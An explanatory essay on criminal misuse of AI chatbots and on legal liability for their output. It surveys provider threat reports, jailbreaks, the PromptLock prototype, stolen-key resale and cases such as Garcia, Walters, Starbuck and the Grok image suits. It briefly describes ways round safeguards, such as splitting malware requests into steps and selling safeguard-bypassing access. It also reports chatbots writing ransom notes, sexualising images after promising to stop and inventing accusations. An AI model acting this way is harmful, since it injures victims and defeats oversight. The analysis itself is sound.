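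Nothing in these accounts suggests that the prosecutors or the court faulted a provider. A case against one would have been difficult because Hayashi had used several services, and the unofficial ChatGPT may have been another company's product connected to OpenAI's model. But providers could have foreseen this kind of misuse. Shen and colleagues found that shared jailbreak prompts succeeded on average more than two-thirds of the time on the version of ChatGPT's model from that month.

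### What providers found on their own services

Much of the public evidence about later cases comes from the providers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) includes these four cases.

| User | What Claude contributed | How Anthropic noticed |
|---|---|---|
| A ransomware seller based in Britain | The difficult parts of the code | Not explained |
| An extortionist who may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month | Help with breaking in, sorting stolen data and writing ransom notes | Investigators were searching for misuse |
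| A Russian-speaking malware developer | Much of the coding | A tool that looks for patterns in conversations while protecting users' privacy |
| A North Korean group that targets programmers with fake job offers | Nothing | Automated checks on new accounts |

The extortionist had told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. An honest tester would say the same, so the claim might excuse Claude's help with the early steps, but not with the ransom notes. Claude also analysed stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and the notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000.

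Anthropic banned the extortionist's and the seller's accounts and developed new ways to detect similar activity. It blocked two of the North Korean group's four accounts before anyone had typed a request, and the group abandoned the other two. Anthropic had less time to stop the Russian-speaking developer, whose malware appeared on the scanning site VirusTotal within two hours of Claude writing the code.

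OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to develop programs for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. OpenAI banned the accounts. It linked them to Russian-speaking criminal groups partly because the users had posted evidence of their work in those groups' Telegram channel. When ChatGPT blocked direct requests for malware, Russian-language users asked for help with the code in steps, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. A second OpenAI report titled *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Korean-language accounts that OpenAI banned, whose activity overlapped with an email campaign against foreign diplomatic missions in South Korea.

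Google's reports show attackers relying on AI more over time. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun using malware that calls on AI to change its behaviour as it runs. The group's next report, in February (2026), described productivity gains in writing malware, and another *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* in May (2026) described AI use on an "industrial scale". That month, Google also announced that it had found, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. Google disables the accounts of people who misuse its own model, Gemini.

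Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes the most ambitious cases. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until they no longer did. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. One French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties, media and think-tanks, and published a service for searching by name for people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate.

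### The ransomware that came from a university

Providers can read the conversations in which a user builds malware, but security companies often have only the finished program. In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program contained fixed prompts for a language model, which wrote harmful scripts while the program was running. BeyondMachines' *ESET reports AI-Powered ransomware called "PromptLock"* identifies the model as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b. The same model had produced no hateful text in Becker and colleagues' test, so a model that refuses one kind of harmful request may still comply with another.

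PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University's Tandon School of Engineering. ESET found it on VirusTotal, where the researchers had uploaded it, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. The school says in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* that ESET learned of the program's origin two days after announcing the discovery. In its correction of 3 September, ESET says only that the prototype "closely resembles" the samples. The program does not work outside a laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

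ESET called PromptLock a proof of concept from the start and still considers it the first known AI-powered ransomware, which may be right. ESET could tell from the code what the program was built to do, but not who had written it or whether anyone meant to attack with it. The person who uploads a file to VirusTotal may be a criminal checking whether antivirus products detect it, a victim, or a researcher.

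The same caution applies to the Russian-speaking developer's malware. Anthropic treated uploads from Russia, Britain and Ukraine as a sign that someone might be using it, but some could have come from people investigating it. However, Anthropic had much better evidence than ESET about who had made the malware and why.

Investigators can sometimes tell that a model wrote a program, but this does little to identify the people responsible. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress recognised an AI-written script from a break-in that June. The clues included a placeholder server name that nobody had replaced and far too many colours in the output. Huntress could not tell from such clues which company's model wrote the script, so it would not have known which provider to warn.

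### From crime chatbots to stolen accounts

Criminals who don't want to get around a provider's safeguards themselves can pay someone else to do it. *Malla* (2024) studied underground services that sold language models for crime. Some sellers connected their service to a commercial model against its rules, while others packaged an "uncensored" open-weight model. Buyers found a service through an advertisement, paid on the seller's website, and asked it for malicious code, deceptive emails or scam pages.

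These sellers were deployers, like the developers of Alien Chat, but they were more clearly to blame. Alien Chat's lawyer could argue that the developers had only wanted better conversations, but someone who advertises a chatbot for writing ransomware can't claim a similarly harmless aim.

By 2026, people were also selling stolen access to ordinary commercial models. According to Anthropic's September report, thieves collect API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and sell them through brokers to unauthorised resellers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group of resellers sold cheap access to "Claude" that was really another model, and stole the buyers' Anthropic logins. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days while trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it.

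When an attacker uses a stolen key, the attack appears to come from the key's owner. During break-ins linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money, an attacker took a victim's AI key and used it against other organisations for about three weeks. The activist with 42 targets also used stolen keys. If a provider only bans the account, it cuts off the victim, and the attacker can still switch to another key.

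### Whether chatbots make unskilled people dangerous

Anthropic claims in its September report that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". The best example is probably the British ransomware seller from the year before. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the encryption or the features that evade detection without Claude, yet the packages sold for $400 to $1,200. However, Anthropic inferred this from the seller's use of Claude, and people also ask for help with things they could do more slowly themselves. Its report does not identify anyone a buyer attacked with the product.

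Hayashi's case is a weaker example because, although he had no training, a court can convict someone of creating ransomware without showing that it would work well against a real company.

Many of the other users already had relevant skills. The Russian-speaking developer in Anthropic's report knew Windows well, and so did the user in OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025). One of the two Chinese undergraduates had been an intern at a security company. In October 2025, OpenAI saw no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI thought most attackers were using AI to speed up familiar methods.

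A South Korean case allows a rough comparison of one attacker with and without AI. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that police suspect seven people of stealing 8.2 million pieces of data from more than 90 organisations since September 2025. 何's *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (2026) reports that the alleged ringleader had studied art and sport and learned hacking from videos and blogs. The same person also had professional experience, having carried out mock attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022.

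At the end of August 2026, the ringleader started using an AI coding agent and Artex, a system that automates the test attacks companies normally hire experts to perform. Police say the group breached 60 companies in the next 44 days. That leaves about 30 organisations breached in the previous year.

Before AI: 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.08 a day

With AI: 60 ÷ 44 ≈ 1.4 a day

The rate was about 17 times higher with AI. The police may have missed more of the older break-ins, and the gang may have changed in other ways, but these effects would have to be very large to account for the whole difference. The case supports the view that AI mainly speeds up people who are already skilled, and it shows that speed alone can do a great deal of damage.

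In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used AI to develop malware. Anthropic gave each user a risk score based on their intentions and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. Skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (r = 0.28) and accounted for about 8% of its variation.

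This gives some support to the claim that skill matters less now. However, Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and tools, and an expert who asks simple questions could look like a beginner. The researchers also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample was not random. The share of users with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

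Part of the disagreement is about what counts as help. Anthropic's Fable 5 announcement used "uplift" only for help unavailable elsewhere, while its September report uses it for any additional harm that AI makes possible through speed, scale or depth. The South Korean ringleader had a lot of uplift by the newer definition but may have had little by the older one.

AI also often does only part of the work. In the break-in that Huntress examined, the intruder got in with stolen login details, and the AI-written script only mapped the network. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent. Bitdefender, the security company that employs Baciu, had not investigated a case like it before.

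The evidence that AI speeds up capable attackers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it turns beginners into capable ones. Providers' reports probably miss some beginners, because failed attempts leave little to investigate, and some experts, because they are better at avoiding detection. The balance could also change quickly. None of the cyberattacks in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models, and Google's discovery in May suggests that OpenAI's reassurance from 2025 may already be out of date.

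### Who had to answer

In these cases the authorities pursued the users, as they often did over sexualised images. Hayashi was convicted in Japan, and South Korean police have sent the alleged ringleader's case to prosecutors on accusations that include extortion. The question of responsibility is different for the AI agents that entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, because no user had asked them to.

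Providers have faced less outside scrutiny over malware than xAI faced over Grok's pictures. Regulators in several countries investigated X or xAI, and lawmakers wrote new rules for image generators. In the malware cases, the provider usually investigated its own service, decided what had gone wrong and chose what to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are not typical, and outsiders cannot count the ones it missed.

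One reason for the difference is that victims of malware rarely know that a chatbot was involved. Women could see Grok's name on the altered pictures and complain about them, but a hospital that receives a ransom note can't tell that Claude wrote it unless Anthropic or the police find out. Providers deserve some credit for publishing such failures, since they could often have kept quiet. But their reports are a poor substitute for an outside investigation, because providers have an interest in presenting each case as a success for their detection teams.

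A rule against malicious code would also be harder to write than the European ban on nudification apps, because attackers and defenders often need the same code. Anthropic now sends some requests that could serve either side through a verification programme for security professionals and, on its most capable models, blocks requests for ransomware.

Bans have limited effect when attackers can switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that more of the attackers it found were using several models, and the company's February 2026 report also described attackers switching models between stages of an operation. A provider may then see only a harmless-looking part of the work.

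An open-weight model may have no provider monitoring its use. In autumn 2026, someone broke into several South Korean banks and other lenders. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the security company CrowdStrike traced the attacks to Artex, running mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker had also used xAI's Grok and a model from Zhipu AI, another Chinese company. DeepSeek and Zhipu have released the parameters of many of their models. If the attacker ran downloaded copies, neither company could have seen the requests or closed an account.

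South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI had made hacking easy "even without specialized skills", as Smalley (2026) reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. But the police had not identified the attacker, so nobody knew how skilled that person was. One clue was that the user had asked for help with a security researcher's CV, but the birth date and age they gave did not match, so the details may have been false.

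Parliament had no suspect to question, so it summoned the heads of five large banks to answer for weaknesses in their security. This was reasonable, because banks have a duty to protect their customers' data no matter who attacks them. The summons does not mean the banks are to blame for the attack, nor does it settle whether the developers of the models and of Artex bear any responsibility.

A developer cannot reasonably be blamed for each program that strangers write with its open-weight model, but it can be blamed for releasing the model if it knew, or should have known, that doing so would give attackers much more than they already had. That would be hard to show for a small model like the one in PromptLock. The case would be stronger for a model that could find and exploit new flaws by itself, because the developer could not recall it once it was released. Open release also helps defenders,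 who can study malware without a provider's filter blocking their questions.

Commercial providers' monitoring does not prevent all harm either, and it did not protect the extortionist's victims. But it leaves records, which is why most of the detailed cases published so far involve commercial models. These cases are poor evidence of how much malware people make with models they have downloaded.

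## Lawsuits over whether the company answers for the chatbot's output

Victims who get no help from prosecutors or regulators can sue the company that provides the chatbot. A civil court can order it to pay damages without finding that anyone committed a crime. The company usually argues that someone else supplied or requested the harmful material, or that nobody on its staff knew about it.

American judges have let several of these suits continue but have decided very few. When a company files a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. If they would, the case moves to discovery, in which the two sides collect evidence from each other. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. A company that loses a motion to dismiss can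 therefore still win at summary judgment or trial.

The table shows which cases have produced a decision on the merits, meaning a decision about who was right.

| Case | Output in dispute | Latest reported result | Decided on the merits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Wrong advice about a refund | The airline had to pay (February 2024) | Yes |
| Walters v. OpenAI | A false accusation of embezzlement | OpenAI won (May 2025) | Yes |
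| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Chats with a boy who later died | Most claims could proceed (May 2025); settled in January 2026 | No |
| Campact v. xAI, in Hamburg | A false statement about a group's funding | xAI must not repeat it (September 2025) | Provisionally |
| Bouck v. Meta | AI-written text in fraudulent advertisements | Passed Section 230, then dismissed on other grounds (June 2026) | No |
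| Starbuck v. Google | False accusations of serious crimes | The case can proceed (July 2026) | No |
| St. Clair and others v. xAI | Sexualised images | Disputes over venue and anonymity | No |
| A widow v. OpenAI | Chats with the Florida State University gunman | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case | No |

### Section 230 and the source of the words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects online services from most claims over other people's content. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider" (quoted in Brown, *Does Section 230 Protect AI*). If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the writer but not Meta. In 1997, for example, AOL escaped liability for defamatory posts (Fortune, 2025).

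The Act defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company loses the protection for any material it helped create, so a suit over a chatbot depends on whether the output is someone else's content or the company's own.

The company's best argument is that the user chooses the subject and often the unlawful purpose. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes the argument that a tool is neutral if it works the same way whatever the user intends, and courts have long protected neutral tools. The company can add that its model learned from text that other people wrote and merely "remixes" it. It can also appeal to the reason for Section 230, which is that no service can check millions of messages a day, and a company that had to answer for every one might offer far less. That concern applies to chatbots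 at least as much as to internet forums.

Plaintiffs reply that the harmful sentence did not exist until the company's software generated it. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that the law does not protect such output, although a legislator's later opinion does not bind a court. According to the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, the argument that a chatbot only remixes existing text should fail when a plaintiff can prove that a false claim had never appeared before. The article also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people, too, rearrange existing words and are still liable when the result is libelous.

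The plaintiffs have the better argument for most output, because the words "in part" mean that a user's contribution does not cancel the company's. The exceptions include output such as Tay's word-for-word repetition of a Nazi slogan, where a user had supplied the whole text. A faithful summary of a libellous article is harder to classify, but any accusation the chatbot adds is new content.

Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal court in Northern California, made a similar distinction on 24 March 2026 in two suits over fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares the rulings. In Suddeth v. Meta, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg dismissed that case because the scammers alone had chosen the false content. In Bouck v. Meta, the plaintiffs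 alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text, and Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. He accepted that the tools needed the scammers' "inspiration" but considered the resulting language Meta's creation.

Seeborg also thought that even a quick look at the advertisement would have aroused suspicion. Meta replied that its review was automated, so no person had looked. Seeborg would not let the company plead ignorance on the grounds that "it tasked some software program with doing the first pass". Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects that the judge did not explain when a company knows what its software has processed, or why automating the review should count as deliberately avoiding knowledge. The objection is fair, because Meta would clearly have known about the advertisement if it had ignored a flag from the software, but might only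 have been careless in choosing or testing the software if the software had missed it. Katten expects that plaintiffs will probably have to prove that a company knew more than it could learn by processing the generated content.

The Bouck plaintiffs got past Section 230 but still lost in June. They had argued that Meta helped write false statements about shares, which made their case one about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such suits when they rest on state law.

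Courts still disagree about algorithms that recommend other people's posts, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, but in those cases someone outside the company wrote the post. Companies seem less confident that Section 230 protects them when their own chatbot generates the text. Character.AI did not use it as a defence in the Garcia case, according to the website AI Standard of Care. In July 2026, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) described courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the law at the motion-to-dismiss stage.

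### What makes a chatbot's design defective

Product liability lets plaintiffs sue over how a company built its chatbot instead of over a particular sentence it produced. They have to prove that the design was defective and that the defect contributed to the harm, but not that anyone at the company saw the output.

In *Defective by Design?*, Baldocchi explains the test for defective design in New York, where one of the suits against xAI began. The plaintiff must show that the company marketed a product whose design was not reasonably safe, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing the injury. A jury weighs the product's usefulness against its risks. New York courts also expect evidence that a safer design was feasible.

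Grok's image editor shows how a plaintiff might meet this test. The risk was large because strangers could publicly sexualise almost anyone's photograph. Undressing real people in images without their consent has no legitimate use that could outweigh that risk. Competing chatbots refused similar requests from Reuters, which is good evidence that a safer design was feasible. The company's best reply is that users caused the harm, since they had to ask for each picture. But a substantial factor need not be the only one, and the editor made such requests very easy to fulfil.

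Many lawsuits over text will be harder to win because the plaintiff would have to show that a change in training, filters or age checks would probably have prevented the particular injury. The company could answer that even a good safeguard sometimes fails, or that the change would have made the chatbot refuse too many harmless requests.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. Setzer had spent months talking with the app's characters and had come to believe he was in love with one. Garcia also sued Google and the company's founders, who had worked at Google before and after running the company.

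The defect claim was about how human the characters seemed. They imitated hesitation and typing, and many insisted they were real people. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children of 12.

Character.AI argued that its app was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The court partly rejected that argument in May 2025. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that the court treated the app as a product when the alleged defect came from its design, but not when it came from the ideas or expressions within the app. That distinction is workable for a missing age check but less clear for a chatbot whose design consists largely of a tendency to say certain things.

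The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred all the claims because users have a right to receive the characters' words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights. But the defendants had compared the chatbot with video games and social media without explaining why text strung together by a language model is speech, and the court was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage".

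Garcia's lawyers announced in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the outputs "are not protected speech". The court had not decided that, and had left the company free to return with a better argument.

The ruling on Google matters for companies that never see a harmful conversation. Under Florida law, Google could be liable for aiding and abetting only if it actually knew of the wrongdoing, and carelessness was not enough. Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had studied the dangers of the earlier model on which Character.AI was based. The court held that this could support a finding that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Such a finding would not require anyone at Google to have read the boy's chats. At trial, though, Google could have argued that studying a technology's general risks is not the same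 as knowing about a defect in someone else's app.

The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury heard these arguments. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the court had dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and denied that it had created, designed or managed the app.

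Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs along with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". An American bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and people with claims have to share what is left with its other creditors, so victims may receive very little even if the provider is liable.

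### The suits over Grok's pictures

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI on 15 January 2026, during the scandal over Grok's sexualised images of real people. She claims Grok was a defective product. She alleges that it sexualised pictures of her, including pictures of her as a child, and continued after replying that it would stop.

Grok's promise does not prove that anyone at xAI knew about St. Clair's request. But if nothing connected the promise to the system that made the pictures, a jury could reasonably see that as a design flaw, because she would have thought she had found a way to complain when she had only received more chatbot output.

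xAI moved the case to federal court and sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that X's terms of service required her to bring any dispute there. Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex*, reports her answer that the terms do not apply, because the case is about pictures that other people had Grok make and not about her own use of X.

Four anonymous plaintiffs in a proposed class action in California face the same obstacle. xAI says that three of them accepted the Texas clause by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use X, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Their lawyers reply that xAI has not shown which screens each of them saw. One of the three opened his account in 2009, when the terms did not mention accepting future changes.

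The fourth plaintiff is not alleged to have used X. She says her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child, and nobody posted the results on X. Terms of service are least relevant to someone like her. Her claim also shows why suing over the tool itself is useful, since X's duties as a platform would not have helped her.

On 30 July, the judge allowed the plaintiffs to remain anonymous because their fears of retaliation were reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). xAI had also asked the judge to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee brought another suit, which Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, described as a possible test of Section 230. If xAI relies on that law, it can argue that users supplied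 the photographs and the requests, to which the plaintiffs can answer that Grok supplied everything that made the pictures sexual.

The Senate voted unanimously in January for the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes recover at least $150,000. According to Baldocchi, it targets individuals who knowingly make, request or distribute the fakes. It would help most when a victim can identify a user who has money, and it would leave largely unresolved the harder question of whether xAI is liable for its chatbot's output.

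### Defamation when no person wrote the sentence

Defamation law developed for statements that people write and publish. In the United States, someone who sues over a false and damaging statement usually has to show that the publisher was at fault. A private person must normally prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", a legal term meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

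A public figure suing an organisation must prove this about the people there who were responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, those people might be a reporter and an editor, whose notes could show what they believed. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) says a chatbot's text "feels authored, although no human wrote it". Nobody at the chatbot's provider held any belief about the text when the user received it.

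Plaintiffs have therefore tried to prove the company's knowledge in other ways. Mark Walters, a radio host, argued that OpenAI knew its model made things up and still marketed ChatGPT as a research tool. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in an unrelated lawsuit, and it replied that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement.

A Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment in Walters's defamation suit in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, lists three grounds, each sufficient alone: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had proved neither negligence nor actual malice, and he had no damages to recover. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) notes that ChatGPT's warnings counted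 against Walters on the first ground.

The court decided this case on the merits, but its decision rested on an unusually sceptical reader. The result could be different if an employer believed a false criminal record and withdrew a job offer. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman worries that the court seemed to imply that a company cannot have acted with actual malice if it has taken steps against invented answers. That would be too generous, because a company can work hard on errors in general and still ignore one it knows about.

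Starbuck v. Google concerns warnings to a company that its chatbot was making false statements. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, began complaining in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was spreading falsehoods about him. A Google employee contacted him but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His side then sent letters to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received them. According to Starbuck, Google's AI produced 22 false statements about him between 14 August and 17 October, including accusations of rape and claims that he had a criminal record.

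On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck is suing only over 22 statements made after the Bard episode, and uses that episode as evidence that Google had been warned. Some coverage, such as Claims Journal's, presented the case as a dispute about Bard's results.

Under Delaware law, Adams had to decide only whether Starbuck's case could possibly succeed, not whether it probably would. Adams did not rule that Google had defamed anyone, or even that an AI system's output can be defamatory, which Google had accepted for the purposes of its motion. Adams had not seen the letters but thought it possible that they identified the same falsehoods, reached the people responsible for Google's AI and led to no correction. Walters had offered no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer given to the journalist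 would probably be false, whereas Starbuck says he told Google beforehand.

Other parts of Starbuck's case are much weaker. He relies on Google's AI for the claims that 2,843,917 people received falsehoods about him and that Google deliberately built in a bias against him. Adams would not rule out that the system could examine its own programming. But a language model does not normally have a record of its conversations with other users, so the number may well be false, as the accusations were. Starbuck will also have to find the recipients. He says two people asked him about things they had read, but he has not named them.

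Treating a provider as knowing about a falsehood once someone has complained about it is a sensible compromise. If knowing that models make mistakes were enough, a provider would be liable for almost every false sentence about a public figure. But a victim would have no remedy for a falsehood the company chose not to correct if an on-screen warning always excused it. A complaint may not solve the problem, because the model may invent a different accusation after each one. A company that knows its chatbot keeps inventing crimes for a named person is arguably reckless, even if it hasn't seen the latest accusation. It could filter criminal allegations about that person, though a broad filter would also block true ones.

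### What OpenAI could have known about the Florida State University shooting

A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI. She says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan the attack. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

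"Could not have known" might mean that no employee had read the chats, or that even a careful reader would not have seen a plan in them. The second would be a strong defence if the transcripts support it. The first is weaker, because OpenAI uses automated tools to look for dangerous conversations and sends some of them to its staff. Judge Seeborg would probably not let a company rely on software to check chats and then argue that no person had read them. But his remarks do not bind a court in Florida.

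Even if OpenAI could have known, it may not have had a legal duty to act. American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime, though courts have made exceptions for some relationships, such as the one between a therapist and a dangerous patient. OpenAI's policy of telling the police about imminent and credible threats suggests that it could have given a warning. But a court should hesitate to turn a voluntary policy into a legal duty, because that might lead other companies to avoid looking for threats.

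A claim that ChatGPT actively helped to plan the attack does not depend on a duty to warn. It is about OpenAI's own product, so it resembles Garcia's case more closely. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in October the widow also argued that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI.

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI, and it wants to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) counted more than 20 suits then pending against the company.

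### When the provider sues the people who misuse its service

In December 2024, by contrast, Microsoft sued a group in federal court in Virginia for allegedly using stolen customer keys to reach AI services that the company hosts. According to Microsoft, members of the group, which it calls Storm-2139, built software that got around the safeguards and sold access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities and other harmful pictures. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

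These early orders did not establish what each defendant had done, but the case against the sellers is much easier to make than one against a provider, because the sellers took other people's keys and deliberately disabled protections. Microsoft relied partly on the federal law against hacking, which requires someone to have accessed a computer without permission. Techdirt reports that an appeals court decided in August 2026 that, under this law, it is a person who accesses a computer, not an AI agent. It can be hard to identify that person in a case about an agent, but in the Storm-2139 case it is clearly the people who used the stolen keys.

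Microsoft was suing over the harm to its own business. The women in the pictures were not parties, and an order closing a website did not compensate them. A victory over the sellers would not show that Microsoft's safeguards had been adequate, although a provider deserves less blame when people have to steal keys and write special software to get harmful images than when they can just ask for them.

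### Two courts that treated the output as the company's own

Courts outside the United States have sometimes settled this question faster because they did not have to determine what anyone knew. Jake Moffatt, a Canadian whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

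In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia called Air Canada's argument "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision was on the merits, but small-claims tribunals do not bind other courts. The customer, Moffatt, had also suffered a clear loss by relying on the company's description of its own prices. Air Canada deployed the chatbot, so the case is little guide to the liability of whoever developed the software.

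Grok's account on X posted a false claim that taxpayers' money financed Campact, a German campaign group. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI not to repeat the claim, with a possible fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement.

Hamburg's order was provisional, and a full trial could end differently. But it shows that the lack of a human author matters much less when a victim only wants a falsehood to stop, because German law does not require proof of fault for such an order. American plaintiffs mostly seek damages, so they have to prove that someone was negligent or worse. An order to stop is also technically hard to follow, because xAI has to prevent the model from generating the same claim in different words and cannot simply delete one sentence.

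### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

Revised European rules are due to make it easier to sue software makers from 9 December 2026. The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a European claimant should not need to argue that point as Garcia did against Character.AI. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date, and each member state must write them into its own law.

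A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account how they can be expected to use it. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. These rules would help someone who cannot see a model's training records or filter settings.

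The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. A woman might have a claim if a generated image made her ill, but not if it humiliated her without causing a recognised condition. The Directive does not cover damage to reputation, so Starbuck could not use it. If malware written by a chatbot destroyed someone's family photographs, the attacker's involvement would not by itself reduce the liability of the chatbot's maker. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital that lost its records would have to rely on other laws.

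The Directive's explanatory notes exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A company could argue that a chatbot's dangerous text answer is also information. The claimant would reply that the defect lies in the system that produced the answer. This reply is close to the distinction between design and expression in Garcia, and European courts will probably have to decide how far it applies.

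### Proposals for a duty of care

*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress impose a duty of care on companies that develop or deploy chatbots. They would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to children, test their products for it and publish the results. The group points out that no federal law specifically requires such tests, and that companies can abandon voluntary promises that get in the way of business.

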